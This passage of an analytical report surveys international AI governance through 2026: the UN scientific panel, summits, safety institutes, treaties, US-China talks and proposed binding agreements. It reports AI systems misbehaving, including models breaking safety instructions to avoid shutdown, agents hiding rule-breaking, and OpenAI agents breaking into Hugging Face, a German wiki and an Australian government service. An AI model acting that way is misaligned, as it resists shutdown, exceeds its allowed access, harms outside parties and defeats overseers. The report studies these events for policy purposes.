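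In its section on safeguards, the panel reports that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and decide when a model is too risky to release. Government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instruments, from laws to corporate ethics codes, and found that few come with any measurement of whether they work. It also doubted that putting a person at the end of an automated process, or at every step, necessarily improves the outcome. People's attention is better directed at uncertain cases, ethical judgments and work that software cannot check.

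The panel wrote that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It cited laboratory tests in which models broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It did not say how likely such outcomes are or when they might occur.

### How sure is the panel?

The IPCC uses a fixed scale on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent. The UN panel has no such scale, so readers have to judge its confidence from its wording. The panel says there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will obey instructions, which is true, but few technologies come with a guarantee. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know how likely the panel thinks a catastrophe is.

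The report lists seven examples of areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, biological weapons and the effectiveness of regulation. Loss of control is not among them, although the Safety Report had found experts sharply divided on it. A disclaimer describes the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, but does not identify who disagreed with which passage.

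The co-chairs used stronger language than is in the report. In a press release by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high on the current path.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticized the report's definition of AI, which describes machine systems that perceive, learn and act but does not mention the people who build them. Elsewhere the panel wrote that decisions about design and deployment are the main causes of harm from AI-driven influence and persuasion. Salvaggio argued that governments could carry the omission into their own policies. A definition doesn't have to assign responsibility, and the report discusses developers' power at length. But the wording affects framing, because it is harder to hold people responsible for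 a system that seems to act alone.

In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on the breach of Hugging Face. The immediate lesson, according to the panel, was that basic cybersecurity practices had been neglected and safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. The panel was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they did. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as a sign of safety. The panel explained its confidence more clearly in this brief than in its July report.

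### Does the world need both reports?

Bengio leads both projects, and they overlap considerably.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Britain commissioned it at the 2023 summit | UN resolution of August 2025; the Assembly can reconsider it in 2027 |
| Authors | About 100 experts, with Bengio as chair | 40 members, with Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs |
| Scope | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and effects of all non-military AI |
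| Role of governments | About 30 nominate advisers, who do not approve the text | They appointed the members but do not approve the findings |
| Timetable | Interim version in May 2024, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Preliminary report in July 2026, first comprehensive report in 2027, briefs in between |

The UN panel relied on the 2026 Safety Report for several central claims. One is the "evidence dilemma", the problem that by the time the evidence on a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The UN's July report added little to the Safety Report's findings on loss of control.

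According to its *FAQ*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the first standing scientific body on AI with a mandate from all member states. The universal mandate matters because 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The panel also covers subjects that a safety report might neglect, such as errors in machine translation. In Tigrinya, spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

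The UN's case is therefore good on membership and on AI's uneven effects around the world. The two groups could reasonably share their work on the dangers of frontier models. The UN panel is also politically useful because Chinese and American experts have put their names to the same warning about control.

### Can a panel be fast and careful?

Even an annual report can be out of date by the time it appears. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow roughly three- to eightfold between one annual report and the next.

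The panel uses briefs to respond more quickly. The one on Hugging Face came out about two months after the breach, which is very fast for an international body. But Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Even the July report shows signs of haste. Its summary states that over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. In the body of the report, the figure is roughly 60 percent, applies only to the United States and starts from 1940, discrepancies that a reviewer would probably have caught.

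The panel also started without rules for reviewing drafts or settling disagreements. In the IPCC, member governments decide such rules together. For this panel, governments could not agree on rules and left the matter to the panel's leaders. At the February vote, Britain's delegate urged the panel's members to write and publish procedures. Doing so would slow the panel much less than line-by-line approval would.

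### Whose evidence, and whose money?

The panel can only synthesize existing research and has no right to test a model or demand a company's records. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that, as a result, the panel's own claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, even though the panel criticizes developers for assessing themselves.

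This objection is only partly fair. The estimate of how fast task length is growing comes from METR, a nonprofit, though it depends on companies for access to some models. The panel also openly acknowledged the problem, and it had no large body of fully independent evidence to use instead. But it could state who produced the data behind each claim. It could do much more if governments with access to unreleased models, such as Britain through its AI Security Institute, shared their results.

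Industry may also influence the panel through its members and funding. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had published neither the amounts donated nor its members' declarations of interest, but stressed that this was not evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so their criticism doesn't come from opponents of the idea.

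*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties would not show that anyone changed a finding, and those donors would have had little reason to want a report that faults the companies' safety testing. The panel could still easily address most of the suspicion by publishing its members' declarations of interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts.

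The panel's independence from governments is better protected. Tucker and colleagues considered it unclear whether states could filter the panel's text, as they do with the IPCC's summary. According to the FAQ, UN officials do not review or approve the findings, and the resolution gives member states no right to do so either. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to any of the text, so the United States, for example, can ignore the report without contradicting anything it has signed.

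### Advice without power

Critics most often complain that the panel cannot act on its findings. It must also leave out military AI, although military rivalry is one of the main reasons governments give for not slowing down.

A panel with the power to regulate would have attracted even more opposition, and the IPCC has been influential without that power. Its first report, in 1990, helped persuade governments to negotiate the climate convention they signed in 1992. Global emissions have still risen in most years since, because agreement about the science did not settle who should bear the cost of cutting them.

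Scientists had a more direct effect on policy to protect the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments accepted binding limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone, then repeatedly tightened those limits as expert panels reported new evidence. Those panels had no more power than the UN's AI panel does, but they advised countries that had already agreed to act on their advice.

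## What have governments agreed so far?

Since 2023, governments have signed declarations at four summits, linked their AI testing institutes, opened one treaty for signature and started several sets of talks. None of these agreements limits how capable an AI system may become, and AI has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. The closest thing to a limit is a promise companies made in Seoul in 2024, and each company decides when the promise applies.

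### Bletchley Park: a shared warning

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and India, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and that such models might be hard to keep aligned with human intent. The declaration committed them to little beyond further research and meetings, and each country remained free to choose its own rules.

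Some British politicians had opposed inviting China, so its signature was a diplomatic success for the hosts. But China did not join the more practical agreement on the second day, in which ten countries, the EU and leading developers said that governments should help test new models before release.

That testing was voluntary and began slowly. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute access to models before release. Later that year, the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and South Korea and France agreed to host further summits, so the signatories kept most of the limited commitments they had made at Bletchley.

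### Seoul: companies promise to set limits

South Korea and Britain held the second summit in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which gave innovation and inclusion equal standing with safety. In a separate statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out when a model's risks become severe, for example if it could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human oversight. China attended but did not sign. The governments hoped to propose common thresholds by the next summit but never agreed on any.

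Companies went further than governments. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. The original sixteen included China's Zhipu AI as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each promised to publish a framework describing which risks it would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

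On paper, that limits development, but the company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the framework. Anthropic, for example, promised in 2023 not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, but dropped that promise in February 2026, Time reported. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by early 2025.

Legislators later made parts of the Seoul commitments compulsory, for example in California's SB 53. A voluntary promise can therefore become the basis for a law, even if some of the companies that made it do not keep it.

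### Paris and New Delhi: from safety to opportunity

France named its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and used it partly to attract business. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in planned private investment. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They called for wider access to the technology, less market concentration, and attention to energy use and jobs. The statement hardly mentioned catastrophic risk, the main subject at Bletchley.

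The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Amodei, who wanted more attention to dangerous models, called the summit a missed opportunity.

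India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where 88 countries and international organizations endorsed the final declaration. They included China and, this time, the United States and Britain. The declaration is voluntary and mostly concerns spreading the benefits of AI through training, shared tools and cheaper access to computing power. It does not propose global governance of AI, so the United States could endorse it even though Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the country totally rejected such governance.

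Developers made new promises in New Delhi to publish anonymized data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. The data would help economists who study jobs, and the tests might catch the kind of medical mistranslation the UN panel found in Tigrinya, but neither promise would stop a company from training a dangerous model.

Support for the declarations grew from 28 countries at Bletchley to more than 80 countries and organizations in New Delhi, but severe risks received less attention. This was partly because Trump returned to office, and his administration opposed international rules that Biden's had at least been willing to discuss. The hosts' interests also mattered. A government with few advanced chips may reasonably worry more about being unable to use AI than about losing control of a model that only a few foreign companies could build. As a result, the only regular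 AI summit for heads of government no longer focuses on the danger that led Britain to start it. Switzerland plans to host the next one in 2027.

### What became of the safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes around the time of Bletchley. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect such institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

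The institutes have run joint exercises in which several of them test the same model and compare results. This work is important because testers can get different answers from one model by wording a question differently, translating it or giving the model more time. Two governments can hardly agree on a limit without agreeing on how to measure models against it. A joint exercise in 2025 covered AI agents, which are harder to test than chatbots because a tester has to follow what they do over many steps.

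Several of these bodies then dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security instead of bias or free speech. That June, the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

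Despite their new names, the British institute still studies loss of control and CAISI still tests models. The network's main weakness, which predates the renaming, is that it has no authority over developers, and an institute can pass on only what a company has agreed to share. China is not a member, but a group of Chinese research bodies presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the time of the Paris summit.

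### The one treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the only binding international agreement devoted to AI as a whole. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Eleven non-member countries helped negotiate the convention, but China did not. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine were among those that signed in 2025.

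A state that ratifies the convention must ensure that its authorities' use of AI respects human rights and does not undermine democratic institutions. People must be able to challenge decisions in which AI significantly affected their rights, and must usually be able to find out that they are dealing with a machine. The state must also assess risks repeatedly and consider whether any uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, though it does not have to impose one.

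The exemptions cover much of what worries people about frontier models:

- National defense is outside the convention altogether.
- States need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still comply with international law.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that nobody has yet made available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
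- States can apply its principles to private companies directly or deal with the companies' risks through "other appropriate measures".

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The convention's research exemption might cover tests of this kind. Lawyers could argue that it doesn't, because a test capable of attacking outsiders interferes with their rights. Even if they won, the convention would require the state to have suitable measures in place but would not stop the company from training its next model.

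The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council. By the end of 2025, more than a year after the first signatures, it did not have enough ratifications. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but the convention would bind the country only after ratification. Its advantage over the summit declarations is that states that join accept legal duties and have to report to the other parties on how they are carrying them out.

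### Talks for everyone, and a call for a few

Every UN member state can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and companies, researchers and campaigners can attend. This is already a gain for the many countries that are not invited to smaller meetings. The General Assembly created the Dialogue in the same resolution as the scientific panel. The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 alongside an existing UN conference on AI, and the General Assembly planned a second meeting in New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarize the discussion, so governments do not have to negotiate a text. The United States has objected to both the Dialogue and the panel.

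In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed another body, a world AI cooperation organization, and his government offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal emphasized helping developing countries obtain and use AI. In September 2026, a foreign reporter at a Chinese government briefing described the organization as recently founded but did not mention its members or rules, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). An organization based on sharing technology could attract many governments without limiting what Chinese or American developers build.

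On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France and Canada were among the countries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies. They promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

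The Paris Call covered the same subject as Bletchley, with far fewer governments. It may be most valuable for letting American companies promise to warn other countries about incidents even though the US government has not joined. But companies promise outside testing only where they consider it "appropriate", so a company can decide against it for a particular model without breaking its promise. The signatories also had less than a month to carry anything out before early December.

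Two weeks later, on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). No government has to respond. The timetable is ambitious, because UN members took 11 months to agree on the terms of the panel and the Dialogue, neither of which can regulate anyone, and a framework with independent oversight would give them much more to negotiate.

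### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have made their agreements on AI mostly by each issuing its own statement. Officials from the two countries first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint text and did not meet again in that format before President Joe Biden left office.

Biden and Xi Jinping reached one specific understanding, in Lima on November 16, 2024. Both governments reported afterward that the leaders had affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's agreement was new.

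The statement has no legal force, and neither country promised to let the other check its systems. It also covers only the final decision to launch. An AI system could still analyze radar data, judge that an attack is under way and recommend a response. A human would make the decision, but a president with ten minutes to decide might have little basis for disagreeing. The statement does rule out the simplest form of automation, a machine with launch authority, though this was easy to agree to because neither government was known to want one.

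### September 2026: two versions of one agreement

Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks could also show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of regular trade negotiations.

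In 2024, security officials and diplomats led the AI talks between the United States and China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles trade with China, now speaks for the American side. This may help, because trade officials meet often and have their leaders' attention. But a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks, and Bessent's department does not test models.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the central passages of both. They describe the same two results in almost the same words: a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The accounts differ in their terms and in what officials added.

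| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | China respects the American choice of term |
| Place in wider governance | The dialogue must not drift toward global governance | The UN should be the main channel |

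The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". But according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice and that the parties could seek consensus as the technology advanced. This disagreement could cause practical problems. If "SI" means AI in general, an ordinary software failure might qualify as an incident, but if a Chinese official takes it to mean superintelligence, nothing that exists today would qualify.

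The difference in the last row of the table is more serious. Kratsios wrote that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), but Foreign Minister Wang Yi wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). Wang also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI together (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026).

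The reporter at the September briefing thought the new mechanism reflected American preferences because it dealt with safety and alerts between two governments instead of a broad set of rules. Asked whether China had changed its position, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated its support for the UN and called the bilateral dialogue part of a stable relationship with the United States, according to Sputnik and Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). His answer shows that the two governments expect different things from the same talks, but not that China has given up on wider rules, since it can pursue both.

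In Washington, China and the US also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, although an AI incident that looked like an attack might involve both.

### A channel without a rulebook

If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and started breaking into computers in Shanghai, Chinese officials might take this for an American cyberattack and retaliate. Through the incident channel, they could quickly learn that the agent was acting against its developer's wishes and how to block it.

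For that to happen, the developer has to notice the escape and tell the US government, which has to decide that the incident is serious enough to report. Someone in Beijing then has to receive, understand and believe the message. Even the first step can fail. OpenAI's agents controlled a German wiki for two months before outsiders found them.

The two countries have not publicly settled the later steps either. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that on November 17, two days before Trump and Xi met again, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what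 should follow an alert. The accounts of their meeting did not provide these details.

Stan reports that before the September summit, American negotiators proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. Such a high threshold would keep trivial reports out of the channel, but it would also exclude many early signs of trouble. In June 2026, for instance, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during training and evaluation. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. American officials might not consider the incident a threat to national security, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have obliged anyone to warn Australia.

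Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Christopher LaRoche draws on the same history in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes. He argues that the channel lacks shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, so one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar problem in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The hotline had opened eight years earlier, so it is not unusual that the AI channel has no rules after two months, though AI may leave less time to write them.

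A working phone line also helps only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with small exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. These would at least give officials on both sides some practice before an emergency.

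### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he hoped the United States and China would use their next meeting to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither subject.

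Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Pacific economies. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Trump told NBC after the meeting that he and Xi favored at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed how to define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The change is modest, since he also said on the day of the meeting that he would not allow strong regulations that suppress "SI".

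Bessent described a more definite result in a CNBC interview the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would be much broader than the nuclear statement of 2024. But in the same interview, Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations. A drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle on its own would break the first rule but might comply with the second. It is also unclear what a person has to do to be "involved", since an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets without examining them is arguably involved in every strike.

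China's published account does not confirm any of this. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions, minimum guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel. Xi's sentence is compatible with what Bessent described, and governments often leave things out of short summaries. But both governments published the commitment on nuclear weapons after the Lima meeting, so the omissions this time are a reason for caution. In February 2026, both countries had also declined to sign a declaration on the responsible military use of AI that 35 governments supported at a conference in Spain.

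It is also unclear whether the dialogue's November exchange, which both governments had announced, took place. Two days before the summit, they had not set a separate date for it. They may have meant the presidents' own conversation to count as the exchange, but neither Xinhua's article nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a session at which officials compared testing methods. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have to divide their time between AI, the trade truce and tariff cuts.

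The table runs roughly from the most binding arrangements to the least.

| Arrangement | How binding | Does it limit AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Legally binding on states that ratify it, once in force | No; it exempts most research and development |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Political commitment that both governments published | No; it restricts one use |
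| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Political commitment that both governments published | No |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Voluntary, though some laws now require similar frameworks | Only if a model crosses a threshold that its developer chose |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Voluntary | No |
| Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi declarations, 2023–2026 | Voluntary | No |
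| Network of AI institutes, 2024 | Voluntary cooperation between public bodies | No |
| Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | An American official's spoken account, which China has not confirmed | No; it would restrict some uses |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Discussion only | No |
| China's AI cooperation organization | A forum for cooperation, as China proposed it | No |
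| Guterres's call for a global framework, November 2026 | An appeal that no government has to answer | Not specified |

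## What would a binding agreement on advanced AI contain?

Researchers and campaigners have written most of the proposals for a binding agreement. They disagree about whether AI development should continue under common rules, slow down or stop. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Others would rely on threats of sabotage instead of a treaty.

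| Design | What it would forbid | What it would permit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Whatever an accompanying treaty bans | Declared and inspected work | Inspectors report violations, and governments decide what to do |
| Joint laboratory | In its strictest form, frontier development anywhere else | Frontier research inside the laboratory | Member states would have to stop rival projects |
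| Certification of countries | Frontier development without a license | Licensed development | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
| Red lines | Particular uses and behaviors | Everything else | Audits and an independent body |
| Coordinated pacing | Progress faster than an agreed rate | Slower progress | Not yet designed |
| Ban on superintelligence (MIRI draft) | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Existing models and specialized AI | Chip monitoring, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
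| Deterrence | Nothing by law | Whatever rivals tolerate | Threats of sabotage |

### Inspectors or a shared laboratory

Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for governing AI. The IAEA checks that countries with civilian nuclear programs do not divert material to weapons. According to Scher and colleagues, it monitors more than 700 declared facilities with inspectors, seals and over 1,400 cameras. An AI agency could inspect data centers in a similar way.

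Inspectors need a rule to check compliance with. For nuclear weapons, that rule comes mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promised not to build them. Creating an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would not settle what developers may train. The IAEA also has to refer serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response. Under the same arrangement for AI, these two leading powers could each block action against themselves.

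Inspections might also reveal technical secrets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover such secrets. The problem could be worse for AI, because an inspector who understands a new training method can remember it and take that knowledge home.

An agreement could instead create a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with countries paying for research together and sharing the results. Marcus recommended a body like this for AI safety. Governments could set one up fairly easily, but it would not restrain anyone outside it. In a stricter version, the joint laboratory would be the only place allowed to develop frontier models. That would end the race between companies, but it would put the most powerful technology under one management. Governments would still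 need a way to find and stop secret projects elsewhere. The United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities in the 1946 Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected.

Researchers at a joint laboratory would not know how to align superintelligence either, so Scher and colleagues would halt development first. They list a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the halt, once alignment research has a long record of success.

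### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues would leave the inspection of companies to national regulators, which should ease fears about leaked secrets. A new international organization would check each country's AI laws and whether it enforces them, and certify the countries that meet a minimum standard. In civil aviation, a UN agency similarly sets minimum standards, and countries such as China accept only foreign aircraft certificates that meet them.

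The standard could require licenses for models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 operations, for companies that train large models, and for data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data center could not rent chips to an unlicensed developer.

Trade restrictions would pressure countries to comply. Certified countries would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. A country might have to write these restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Governments often hope that others will take on the burden of punishing a violator, but these laws would apply the restrictions automatically, and a government would have to change its law to avoid imposing them.

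The scheme's weakness is that a country with a large market could leave and take others with it. If the United States lost its certificate, many countries would probably abandon the scheme rather than stop buying American software. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a key state's departure could set off such a cascade. They also concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. A customs officer can turn away an uncertified aircraft, but can't tell which AI model helped design a car part.

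The proposal leaves out military AI on the grounds that arms control would probably take longer and that civilian rules could serve as a trial. A government could therefore avoid the rules by moving a dangerous project into its defense ministry. Certification would also not prevent superintelligence unless the common standard ruled it out, since a licensed company could otherwise keep building more capable models.

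### Red lines with a deadline

Other campaigners want governments to ban a few things outright. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on September 22, 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and over 50 organizations signed it, according to the OECD. They asked for an international agreement on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

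The proposed bans include lethal autonomous weapons, AI that copies itself, AI control of nuclear systems, mass surveillance and undisclosed impersonation of people, according to Particle.news' *Scientists and Nobel Laureates Urge Binding Global AI 'Red Lines' by 2026*. The call's signatories also wanted audits and an independent body to carry out the agreement. With less than a month left before the 2026 deadline, governments have made no such agreement. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons partly covers AI control of nuclear systems, but it is not binding.

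Red lines have the advantage that governments can agree on one without settling the others, and most AI development could continue. But different red lines need different kinds of rules. A government chooses whether to deploy an autonomous weapon, so a treaty can forbid it from doing so. An AI system might copy itself without anyone choosing that, just as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without instructions to do so. The developer would learn only afterward that its model had crossed the line. To prevent such copying, an agreement would need requirements that apply earlier, such as tests during training or limits on what developers may train.

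The bans that are easiest to define may also be the hardest to get countries to accept. The United States and China declined to sign even a voluntary declaration on military AI this year.

### Preparing to slow down

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By August 2, the software developer Willison (2026) had counted 1,324 signatories, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

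The letter asks for a way to slow AI development later rather than an immediate slowdown, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, saying the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). After the Hugging Face breach, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

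In a prisoner's dilemma, two companies might both prefer slowing down together to racing each other. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. A binding agreement could change this by assuring each company that its rivals face the same limit. It would have to cover China as well, or the same problem would arise between countries.

The letter does not specify the limit. Governments could adopt one of the ideas already before Congress, such as a cap on how much more capable each new model may be, or the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November. They would also need to agree on what would trigger a slowdown and who could end it.

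Scher and colleagues object to waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and chips will spread to more places in the meantime. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive monitoring. The letter's supporters could reply that a pause needs tools that do not yet exist. The two positions are compatible at first, because the MIRI plan also begins with information sharing and research on monitoring. They differ later, because pacing could still lead to superintelligence, though more slowly.

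### From a statement to a draft treaty

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, and the call soon had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Sanders and Casar want Congress to enact a domestic ban.

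People can support a short statement even if they would disagree about how to enforce it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to write down the rules, and it borrowed from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft of November 2025 is much more detailed, with 15 articles and a commentary on each.

For their proposed treaty, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No one could safely test a finished system for that ability, so the treaty would restrict the computing power and research that might lead to one.

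| Training | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
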